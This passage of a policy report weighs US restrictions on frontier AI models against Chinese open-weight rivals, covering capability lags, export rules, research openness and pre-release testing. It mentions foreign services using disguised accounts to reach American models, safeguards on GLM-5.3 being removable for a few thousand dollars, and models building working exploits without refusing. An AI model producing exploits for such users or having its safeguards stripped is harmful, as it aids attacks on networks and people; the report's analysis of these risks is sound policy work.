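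The measured lag also depends on the date. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July and ninth by mid-September. It fell because American companies had released better models. The measured lag will be smaller just after a big Chinese release than just before it.

Measuring the lag in months can also hide how large the gap in ability is, because even a short lag means a big difference when American models are improving quickly. In September, when Mozilla put the lag at about four months, Tom's Hardware reported that the best open-weight model was only three points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index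 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, which set the Chinese models back slightly, but American companies had also released much better models.

For hacking, an American model's advantage is smaller in practice than in the laboratory. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards before testing them, to see the most they could do. A foreign intelligence officer with a disguised account would get the public version, whose classifiers block many hacking requests. GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious requests, but it never refused during CAISI's ten exploit development tasks.

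Hardware requirements, however, increase what American models could add for some units. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a setup with at least 64 AI chips for running it. Mozilla put the best open-weight model that fits on a single server ten points below the best one overall, according to Tom's Hardware. A PLA headquarters can surely get 64 chips, but a small unit with one server on a closed network may have to use a model much weaker than the leading ones. An American model accessed over the internet would add more to that unit's work, if its commanders allowed it.

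### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a service attempts the same kind of task 100 times a month, such as breaking into a certain type of server. It succeeds 40 percent of the time with its own model and would succeed 60 percent of the time with an American one. After six months, it gets a new model of its own and also succeeds 60 percent of the time with that.

With free access to the American model, the service would complete 360 tasks in those six months. A perfect restriction would hold it to 240, so the restriction prevents 120 successes, a third of the total. From the seventh month on it prevents none. The calculation is

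successes prevented = tasks per month × difference in success rate × months to catch up × share of access blocked

which here is 100 × 0.20 × 6 × 1 = 120. Leaks and a faster catch-up both shrink the result:

| | All access blocked | Half of access blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Catches up in six months | 120 | 60 |
| Catches up in three months | 60 | 30 |

If the service's own model improved steadily instead of in one jump, the average difference would be 10 points and every number in the table would halve. Lutnick's 18-day restriction on Fable 5 would have prevented 12 successes on the same assumptions as the top left cell.

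In the illustration, the American model stays at 60 percent, which is unrealistic. If American developers keep improving their models and the government restricts each new one, the 20-point difference could last indefinitely, and a perfect restriction would prevent 240 successes every year. But the government would have to keep foreigners off the best American models permanently, and the cost would grow with every customer turned away.

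Cheap retries would reduce the gain from American models. If a service can make five independent attempts at each task, a model with a 40 percent success rate per attempt will succeed at least once 92 percent of the time, and a model with a 60 percent rate will do so 99 percent of the time. The difference between them falls from 20 percentage points to about 7. Retries with Chinese models are very cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full attempt at its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so one attempt with Claude costs as much as about 71 with DeepSeek.

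Retries don't help with a task that a model can't do. Kimi K3, for example, never achieved arbitrary code execution in the ExploitBench tests, however cheap its attempts were. If a service cares most about tasks like that, an average success rate understates what the American model would add.

A restriction might also slow Chinese developers' efforts to catch up, since they have trained their models partly on the answers of American ones. In late November, Tom's Hardware estimated that the lag could grow to nine months because of American companies' defences against copying and new limits on renting AI chips in other Asian countries. In the illustration, a lag of nine months instead of six would raise the number of successes prevented from 120 to 180.

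### Why a service might avoid American models anyway

When an intelligence officer types a question into Claude, it goes to Anthropic, an American company that can store it and share it with the US government. Even if the officer leaves out secrets, a week of questions about one type of radar would show what the service is interested in. In June Anthropic promised the Commerce Department that it would disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

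The company can also cut off a user. Anthropic's customers around the world lost both models on the night of June 12, with no time to prepare. No military would want to depend on a planning tool that its opponent could switch off at the start of a war. A model that runs on the service's own machines avoids this risk. UK AISI lists the same advantage for ordinary users of open-weight models, because developers can't withdraw or change those models.

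These are strong reasons for keeping American models away from secret material, but plenty of intelligence work isn't secret. Thousands of legitimate researchers look for flaws in popular software, so it is hard to tell from such a request who sent it. A service might also want the American model's answers to train its own model, or might need help only once, to write a program it can then use for years.

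The way people with ties to the PLA have used American models fits this mixed picture. The researcher linked to the Academy of Military Sciences who planned attacks on Taiwan's air defences wrote the software for it with Claude's help, then connected it to a model on an internal network. If that is the usual pattern, American models add most of their value while someone is building a tool, and closing the account afterwards takes little of it away.

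### Russia, Iran and North Korea

In April 2026, the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy told a House committee that threat actors in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were all using AI in cyber operations, citing analysis by private companies (Sutton, 2026). Of the four countries, only China makes models close to the frontier. The other three could try to hide their identity to use American models, or they could download Chinese ones, so how much an American model would add for them depends mainly on how good the free Chinese models are.

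Russia has its own models, such as GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber, but they are weaker than the leading Chinese models. Russian hackers have used both Chinese and American models. The GRU-linked malware LAMEHUG relied on Qwen, while a group that Anthropic links to Russia's civilian SVR used Claude to rebuild its malware and sort stolen files. That group could have downloaded a Chinese model for free, so its choice of Claude suggests that Claude was better for the work or at least more convenient, but not how much worse the group would have done with Qwen.

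Iran's services probably have more trouble finding hardware, because US sanctions make it hard to buy AI chips openly. But in August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. An Iranian unit with a few gaming computers might therefore be about a year behind the frontier, rather than four to seven months, and would gain more from an American model than a well-equipped PLA unit would. Even so, the Iranian work that has come to light, such as handbooks on US ships compiled from public data, doesn't need a frontier model.

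North Korea's best-documented use of American AI is to earn money. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies despite poor English and weak technical skills. Any competent chatbot would help these workers a great deal, and Claude probably helps them only slightly more than a Chinese chatbot would. No comparable use by North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau has been publicly reported.

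All three countries depend on Chinese developers continuing to publish strong models, which became less certain in late 2026. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their newest models before release, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad.

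Such a ban wouldn't take away models that Russia, Iran or North Korea had already downloaded. GLM-5.3 has been available since August, and existing copies would keep working. But the three countries would fall further behind with each new generation of models unless China made exceptions for them. American restrictions would then matter more against Russia than they do now, because a Russian hacker who couldn't use Claude would have to use an ageing model.

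Now that Moonshot and Tencent hold back hacking abilities, the strongest open-weight model overall is no longer necessarily the one a hacker would choose.

### The case for looking at absolute capability

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June for judging risk "in absolute terms", by what Chinese systems can do as well as how far they lag behind American ones (CNAS 2026). It assessed models from seven Chinese developers and concluded that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations.

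An attack that takes down a hospital's network does the same harm even if the attacker's model is six months out of date. A constant lag can also give false reassurance, because a model that stays six months behind the leading models will still pass every dangerous threshold they pass, six months later.

According to the House committees, an American developer reported in September that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could download GLM-5.3, and the House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove its safeguards. The committees conclude that it's no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in hacking.

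Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a practical version of the same problem. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 per attack, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla has to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and updating users' browsers, whether or not an American model could produce such attacks for less.

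In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written while Lutnick's order was still in force, Uren (2026) argued that limiting Mythos no longer mattered because freely available models had caught up. That was premature in June, because CAISI's tests in July found that GLM-5.2 was far worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits. By September, Uren was roughly right about Mythos Preview, but American companies had by then released stronger models, and the same argument had started again about those.

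A government can use absolute capability to judge how dangerous the PLA's hackers are and how much to spend on defence. To judge whether cutting off an American model would make them less dangerous, it needs to know how much the model adds to what they already have, which is relative capability. The better the Chinese models are, the less a cut-off achieves. CNAS's findings about Chinese hacking ability are therefore better evidence for fixing vulnerable networks than for restricting Claude.

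The lag still has some value to defenders. UK AISI calls it "preparation time", the months in which defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers have anything as good without safeguards. Four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser many times but far too short to replace a water utility's control systems, and an intelligence service that wants to break into those systems can wait until it has such a model.

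## What does open international AI research contribute, and what do restrictions cost it?

About two-thirds of the leading AI researchers who work in the United States earned their first degree in another country, most often China. Rules that treat foreigners as a security risk could therefore do American AI companies a lot of harm. But the evidence that openness helps is much stronger for some kinds of openness than for others, and China's military has also benefited from openness.

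### Four kinds of openness

People who defend or attack "open" AI research may mean any of four things:

- Published papers. A paper explains how a method works, but the reader still needs skilled people, data and computing power to use it.
- Open weights. Other people can study or retrain the finished model, and the developer can't take it back.
- Foreign access to closed models. The customer gets only answers, and the developer can end the arrangement at any time.
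- Foreign researchers in American labs. They bring their own ideas and learn things the lab never publishes. Some later take that knowledge to another country.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's order of June 2026 restricted foreign customers and foreign staff, but not papers or open weights. Evidence about one kind of openness doesn't necessarily support another. The long success of published science, for example, doesn't prove that a stranger abroad should be able to use Fable 5.

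### The American rule on fundamental research

The United States had a similar argument about the Soviet Union in the 1980s. Intelligence studies had found that Eastern Bloc spies were targeting research at American universities and federal laboratories, although this was a small part of their effort. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which the Defense Department helped sponsor, concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open scientific communication had contributed little to the transfer.

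President Reagan responded in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. His policy was that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, not product development or research that a company keeps to itself. If national security requires control, the government has to classify the work, preferably before it awards the grant.

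The directive has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned relieved academics that Reagan had left himself a loophole. But later officials kept the policy. In 2010 Ashton Carter, then an under secretary of defense, told the military services not to restrict disclosure of fundamental research unless it was classified, according to FAS (2010).

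Reagan's directive covers only federally funded research. The export rules have two exemptions that also apply to research that companies fund themselves.

The exemption in section 734.7 covers published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists libraries, open conferences and free posting on the internet among the ways to publish. A draft also counts as published if its author sends it to a co-author, reviewer or conference organiser and intends it to become public.

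The exemption in section 734.8 covers fundamental research before it is published. Suppose a professor in Ohio and a doctoral student from China invent a training method and plan to publish it. The student can read the unpublished code without a licence. If the professor then agrees to keep the code secret for a sponsor, the exemption ends. A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without ending the exemption, according to BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*.

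These exemptions limit the military-intelligence rule, because section 744.22 covers only items subject to the export rules. Weights that a developer posts for anyone to download and share seem to count as published. If so, GRU officers can download an American open-weight model without anyone needing a licence, though an American who helped them install it might break the separate ban on support.

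The government could close this gap by controlling model weights, as it already controls some published encryption software and computer files for making gun parts.

### Where the exemptions leave the frontier labs

A frontier lab's published papers are exempt from export controls, but most of what makes the lab valuable is not. Companies such as Anthropic keep their best models' weights, source code and training methods secret. Under BIS's rules, research results that a company decides to keep proprietary become subject to export control if they are of a type the rules cover. A foreign employee doesn't always need a licence to see them, but the Commerce Department can require one.

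Outside researchers have a related problem, because the exemption covers the results of fundamental research but not controlled technology supplied for that research. A professor in Toronto who wanted to examine the weights of a closed American model couldn't rely on the exemption, even if the resulting paper would be free to read.

The Harvard Law Review essay on the June order suggests that Anthropic might have used the published-information exemption for Fable 5, since it had released the model so widely. This defence would be awkward because Anthropic's best argument against the order was that customers never receive the model, which is hard to reconcile with claiming to have published it.

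Unpublished weights may also still face specific export controls. A Biden administration rule from January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, but it only stopped enforcing it. The rule remains in the regulations, and the Commerce Department could enforce it again without notice, according to a legal analysis in the National Law Review.

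### Who does American AI research

The best figures on researchers come from studies of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which use the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where that person is from. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives figures for 2019 from a sample of 675.

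| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors: Chinese first degree | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| All authors: working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| All authors: working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Authors working in the United States: Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% | About 42% |

The 38 percent comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, which cites an earlier edition of the same research. Adding the four-point rise that Carnegie reports gives 42 percent. The Economist found a lower share in a random sample of 600 papers from the 2025 conference. About 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China and another 35 percent had one from the United States, according to La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*. By either estimate, there are at least as many Chinese graduates as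 American ones.

Conference authors aren't typical employees. The Economist also looked at 483 people whom OpenAI credited with work on GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, and found that 15 percent had a degree from a Chinese institution. The share can be much higher at the most senior level. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (Metz and Tan, 2025) reports that the 11 researchers Meta's Mark Zuckerberg named for a new laboratory in June 2025 were all immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

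Immigrants also start many of America's AI companies. Forbes's 2025 list of the 50 most promising AI startups included 42 American firms, and IFP, a Washington think tank, found that 25 of those, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had an immigrant founder. The next generation looks similar, since foreigners make up 70 percent of full-time graduate students in AI and related subjects in the United States, according to EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance*.

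None of these figures shows how many people a ban on foreigners would affect. Many researchers with foreign degrees have become American citizens or permanent residents, and the export rules don't treat them as foreign persons.

### How much Americans and Chinese work together

Researchers in the US and China wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025). Metz and Tan report that Microsoft, which has long had laboratories in China, shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 prominent papers after 2018.

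A large total says little by itself, because the two biggest producers of AI papers would often work together even if everyone chose partners at random. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, corrected for this. Using almost two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, they estimated how many joint papers each pair of countries would write by chance, given how much each collaborates overall. They then calculated a score:

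z = (actual joint papers − expected joint papers) ÷ standard deviation

Gallo and colleagues score pairs of countries by comparing the number of papers they write together with the number chance would predict. If chance predicts 1,000 joint papers, give or take 50, and two countries write 850, their score is −3. A score above 2 counts as a significant tie. Between 2017 and 2021, the United States had significant ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had none with each other. The number of joint US-Chinese papers had grown since 2000 but had fallen increasingly far below what chance would predict.

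US and Chinese researchers were drifting apart long before Washington began to worry about AI models, which matters for judging restrictions. More recent data suggest that politics made the split worse. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million publications and describe a split into two camps from 2022 to 2025. Zhang told The Wire China that US-China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) connects a fall in international work on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to less cooperation between the two countries. The pandemic began in the same period, so the decline can't all be blamed on politics.

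*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner in AI safety since 2017, but that most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. If the two countries stopped collaborating entirely, American safety research would therefore lose only a small share of its papers, but the countries would lose one of their few regular channels for discussing AI safety.

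Even a mistaken restriction can do lasting damage. In March 2026 the NeurIPS organisers published a handbook that seemed to bar every institution in a broad US sanctions database, including major Chinese AI companies. They apologised and reversed the restriction four days later, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers. By then Chinese scientific bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott, The Wire China reports. The China Association for Science and Technology still refuses to count papers from the 2026 conference when it assesses scientists. One Chinese researcher said many colleagues had decided not to submit work because they feared looking politically incorrect at home.

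### What open weights make possible

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights. Researchers need the weights to study a model's internal calculations as it plans an attack, because a company that sells only the model's answers doesn't show them. They also need the weights to test how easily someone could retrain a model to drop its safeguards. Open weights let other scientists repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which may be impossible with a closed model because the company can change or retire it.

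Security researchers benefit in a similar way. For example, Epoch AI's Firefox tests of GLM-5.3 gave browser makers a reason to ship updates faster. But a foreign intelligence service can learn from the same tests and keep the model.

Countries without a frontier lab use open weights to build their own systems. The United Arab Emirates developed its K2 Think model from Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore also moved its main national model to Qwen. By mid-2026, according to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large service that connects customers to many models. American restrictions on open weights would now do little to reduce the supply, because so much of it comes from China.

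### What defenders get from closed models

The strongest models for finding software flaws are closed, so defenders depend on the models' developers for access. Vulnerability reports reached record levels in the months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview, but the totals don't show how many of the flaws a frontier model found, or how many a weaker model would have missed.

Much of the world's software relies on shared open-source code, so when a programmer in Germany finds and fixes a flaw in a common library, the fix also protects an American hospital that uses the library. A rule that lets only Americans use the best model would keep it from many of the people who maintain that code.

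The June order took both new Anthropic models away from these users, though selected organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks. The harm was probably small, because two weeks is short compared with the years that flaws often go unnoticed. A restriction lasting months would use up much of the head start that defenders have before open-weight models catch up.

### Anthropic's foreign staff

The June order also cut off Anthropic's own foreign employees from Mythos 5 for two weeks and from Fable 5 for slightly longer. Anthropic has not said how many people this affected or which projects stopped.

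The industry's fear extends beyond those two weeks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites a report in The Information that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models. Companies objected, and an executive order in June did not include the idea. The Newswire article notes that Lutnick's retreat applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the government could impose similar restrictions on another lab's next model.

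Officials have reason to worry about foreign staff at AI companies, who can see unreleased models, source code and weights that customers cannot. Staff also test models for dangerous abilities before release, and a test of whether a model can design a weapon might show the tester controlled weapons information. But companies also use these tests to find out whether a model is unsafe, so removing experienced testers because of their nationality could leave the public less protected.

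### Allied reactions

The order treated Britain and France the same as Russia. Days later, at the G7 summit in France, President Emmanuel Macron raised the matter at lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the National Law Review, he warned that if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off ...", it would hurt the economies that build on American AI and the American companies.

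Macron had an interest in saying so, since France is home to Mistral, the main European developer of large models. But his point about the companies is hard to dismiss. A bank in Paris that builds its customer service on Claude needs to know that Claude will still be available next month, and Anthropic's customers had no warning on June 12.

American allies have few alternatives to US models because the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. A European company that wants a model Washington can't switch off will often choose a Chinese open-weight one, which American officials don't want. The National Law Review's figures on Chinese models don't show that the June order caused any such switch, as the models' popularity had already been growing for well over a year.

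### The China Initiative

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is the nearest precedent for a crackdown on foreign researchers. The first Trump administration started it to catch economic spies, but it ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage, according to The Wire China. Many of the best-known cases collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang report that in a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government.

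It's less clear how many scientists it drove out. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies that found the number of Chinese-born researchers leaving the United States rose sharply across many disciplines. They also traced 100 leading AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still there, ten worked in China and three were elsewhere. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese students who came for doctorates stayed long term, so the AI researchers left at roughly the usual rate.

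AI may be an exception because American companies pay so well. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 work in business. The sample also includes only people who had already built careers in the United States, and a hostile climate may discourage those who haven't yet come more than those already there. Carnegie's figures fit this explanation. The share of Chinese-educated authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking universities had become very hard to find.

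Jobs in China have also improved, with pay now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, and the United States has tightened its visa rules. Visas were already a problem in 2021, when 69 percent of US-based AI researchers in one survey called them a serious obstacle to good research (Kraus 2025, *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent*). Career data alone can't separate the Initiative's effect from these other causes.

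Departures also don't measure its effect on the work of people who stayed. The same professor is very careful about contact with colleagues in China, although his research is public. Ren Mengye of New York University said people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. Some joint projects presumably never start, but a count of published papers can't show which ones, or how good they would have been.

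Suspicion of China can also lead a company to lose staff. Metz and Tan report that Yao Shunyu, a Chinese researcher, left Anthropic for Google in 2025 partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly called China a serious security threat. Both companies are American, so the move was not a loss to the United States.

### What China's military has gained from openness

Chinese military researchers have used at least three of the four kinds of openness. One PLA unit closely followed a published American method for describing computer code, and the Academy of Military Sciences built on Meta's open weights. A researcher linked to the academy used Claude, a closed model, to plan attacks on Taiwan's air defences.

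Training foreign researchers contributes less directly. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers named on DeepSeek's seven main papers. Eighty had worked or studied at an American institution, and most of those 80 are now in China. The 80 are also the most accomplished group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. DeepSeek and Moonshot are civilian companies, but PLA buyers have asked for both companies' models by name. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

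American universities therefore helped train people whose work the PLA now wants. Turning those students away would not have stopped that work, though. Of the 271 DeepSeek authors whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 145 had never worked or studied outside China. And for each student who, like Yang, went home, several contemporaries stayed and now work for American companies.

Spying is a separate danger. Metz and Tan call fears that Chinese employees will steal secrets "not unfounded", but their example is a hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, and they don't say that the hacker was Chinese or had help from an employee. Kraus accepts that a tiny fraction of Chinese researchers might steal for their government. He argues that better security would address this with fewer drawbacks than keeping everyone out, and that China is now too close behind to gain much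 from copying. That last point is weaker for hacking capabilities, where a lead of a few months can matter a lot.

Some also complain that China takes advantage of American openness without returning it. The complaint has some merit. InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026) reports that Beijing can now stop citizens from leaving the country for months or years if they break its export controls and threaten its industrial or technological security. Few American researchers work in China, so Americans have little chance to learn from the inside how Chinese labs operate.

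The movement of AI researchers between China and the United States mostly favours the United States. In the Carnegie Endowment's 2025 sample, there were 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated one in China. Chinese companies have been more open with model weights, publishing their best models while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. American researchers have learned from that work. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed some of the industry's practices. This openness may not last, given the recent moves by Alibaba and China's commerce ministry to hold models back.

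## How do governments and their critics weigh security against openness?

Nobody has published a full account of what restricting a frontier model prevents and what harm it does, so US officials have acted without one. Since June 2026 they have relied on voluntary testing of new models before release, backed by the threat of export controls, and on tighter limits on renting American chips abroad. Many critics accept that some models are dangerous but object to secret standards, doubtful legal authority and rules that treat allies as suspects.

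### What a decision-maker has to compare

A restriction makes sense if it prevents more harm than it causes. The harm prevented depends on four things:

harm prevented = marginal uplift × share of access blocked × months until the service catches up × harm per successful operation

The costs are the flaws that defenders don't fix, the research that doesn't happen, lost sales, and allies' lost trust in American suppliers. Only some of these terms have good numbers:

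| Term | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal uplift | The gap between American and Chinese models in laboratory tests | How much better a real intelligence unit works with the American model |
| Share of access blocked | The fraudulent accounts that developers caught | The accounts they missed |
| Months to catch up | Four to eight by most 2026 estimates | How far a restriction lengthens the delay |
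| Harm per operation | The damage from some known attacks | The damage from secret ones |
| Lost defence | Total vulnerability reports | How many flaws a weaker model would have missed |
| Lost research | The share of researchers educated abroad | Projects that stopped or never began |
| Lost trade and trust | Very little | Customers who switched because of a restriction |

The share of access by foreign military intelligence services that a developer blocks may be the hardest figure to measure, because the developer can count only the accounts it catches. It could estimate how many it misses by having its own staff open disguised accounts and counting how many go undetected.

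Congress may require some of the missing measurements. In August, a Republican and a Democratic senator proposed an annual government comparison of Chinese and American AI, including models, chips and computing capacity, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. A House committee had approved its own version 47–0 in January. But an annual report would be slow to track a gap of only a few months.

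### A precedent from 2024

The US government has tried to assess marginal risk before. In 2023 President Biden asked the Commerce Department whether to restrict open-weight models. The department's telecommunications agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), collected 332 public comments and responded with the report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

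NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met the three conditions listed in its report's *Background* chapter. Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that can write code that attacks web browsers.

- The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. If anyone can already get the same attacks from a closed model, publishing the weights adds nothing.
- The risk must be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or much smaller models.
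- The risk must go beyond what models with published weights already make possible. If GLM-5.3 writes the same attacks, a second such model adds little.

People who use this argument tend to leave out NTIA's caution that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another equally unsafe one.

NTIA decided against restricting open weights at the time. It wanted officials to collect evidence, set thresholds for each kind of risk, and consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. It also wanted them to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it. CAISI and others now measure this lag.

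NTIA acknowledged a serious weakness in the approach. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may come too late to prevent its release.

Current policy follows NTIA on open weights, since no federal rule specifically restricts their publication, but not on closed models. In June, President Trump ordered the NSA's director to decide which models need special handling by testing their hacking abilities against a classified threshold. The order doesn't require comparing those abilities with those of models a foreign service could already download.

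Hoefer suggests that officials may drift towards judging models by ability alone because testing one model is much easier than tracking everything an adversary could use instead. He points out that CAISI already tests frontier models, but that the government has published no standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

In 2024 NTIA gave seven examples of organisations that published model weights, and none was Chinese. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so a limit on American releases would leave them available.

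### Testing before release

Trump signed his order on June 2, ten days before Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

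The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory licence for new models. It leaves every department's existing legal powers intact, so Lutnick's letter didn't formally contradict it, but a developer who reads both will probably hesitate to skip the review. Trade lawyers writing on Mondaq call the process "not-so 'voluntary'" and cite reports that the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with a small group of approved organisations.

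A May draft allowed 90 days for the review, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). If open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day review could use up as much as three quarters. The real loss may be smaller, because Chinese developers who train on an American model's answers can't start until they have access to the model.

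CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the details of its framework for testing AI models by early August. The administration had still not published them on September 10. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the test results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

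The review is also narrow. It would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones, according to a Politico report cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. It would not cover the Chinese models that the FBI found most often in attackers' copies of Artex.

### Weights and chips

The Biden administration had taken a different approach in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips worldwide and the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open models. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that BIS would also enforce security conditions for storing the most advanced models.

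Nvidia, which wanted to keep selling chips, made a marginal-risk argument against the rule. It objected that the rule would control technology already found in gaming computers and would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security".

The Trump administration had stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule before a new rule formally ended it and removed its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule has been in force since November 19, 2026, so Commerce can no longer revive that control without notice. BIS can still use the military-intelligence rule or another letter to a single company.

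Ending the control matters less for theft than it may seem, because people who steal weights would not have applied for a licence anyway. The larger loss may be the security conditions that would have applied to weights a developer legally kept abroad.

The November rule deals mainly with chips. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop this. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or another listed country. The list has 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026).

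The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, each rated at just under 16,000 units. Mozilla's suggested setup for running Kimi K3 has 64 chips. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the training of new Chinese models than to stopping a military unit from running a model it has already downloaded.

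Exporters must also obtain a data centre's checks on who owns its customers. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. Data centres that already supply large amounts of computing to such companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a licence.

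The rule may even apply to some remote use of models. BIS also treats the rule as covering computing that a data centre sells to, for example, a Singaporean customer who trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

It is unclear whether BIS has the power to do all this, given its earlier opinions on cloud computing. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had also pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House passed the act by 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by November 17, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The act will lapse unless the Senate passes it before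 the current Congress ends in early January.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a better case here than it had in June, because it has tied the licence to the export of a physical chip. Its case is weaker when a data centre that already has the chip changes its customers, which BIS treats as a new transfer.

Lawmakers now want to go further by adding chip limits to the annual defence bill, and one version would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Leaders of both parties in the House support including some chip restrictions. Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have promised to investigate the administration's chip exports.

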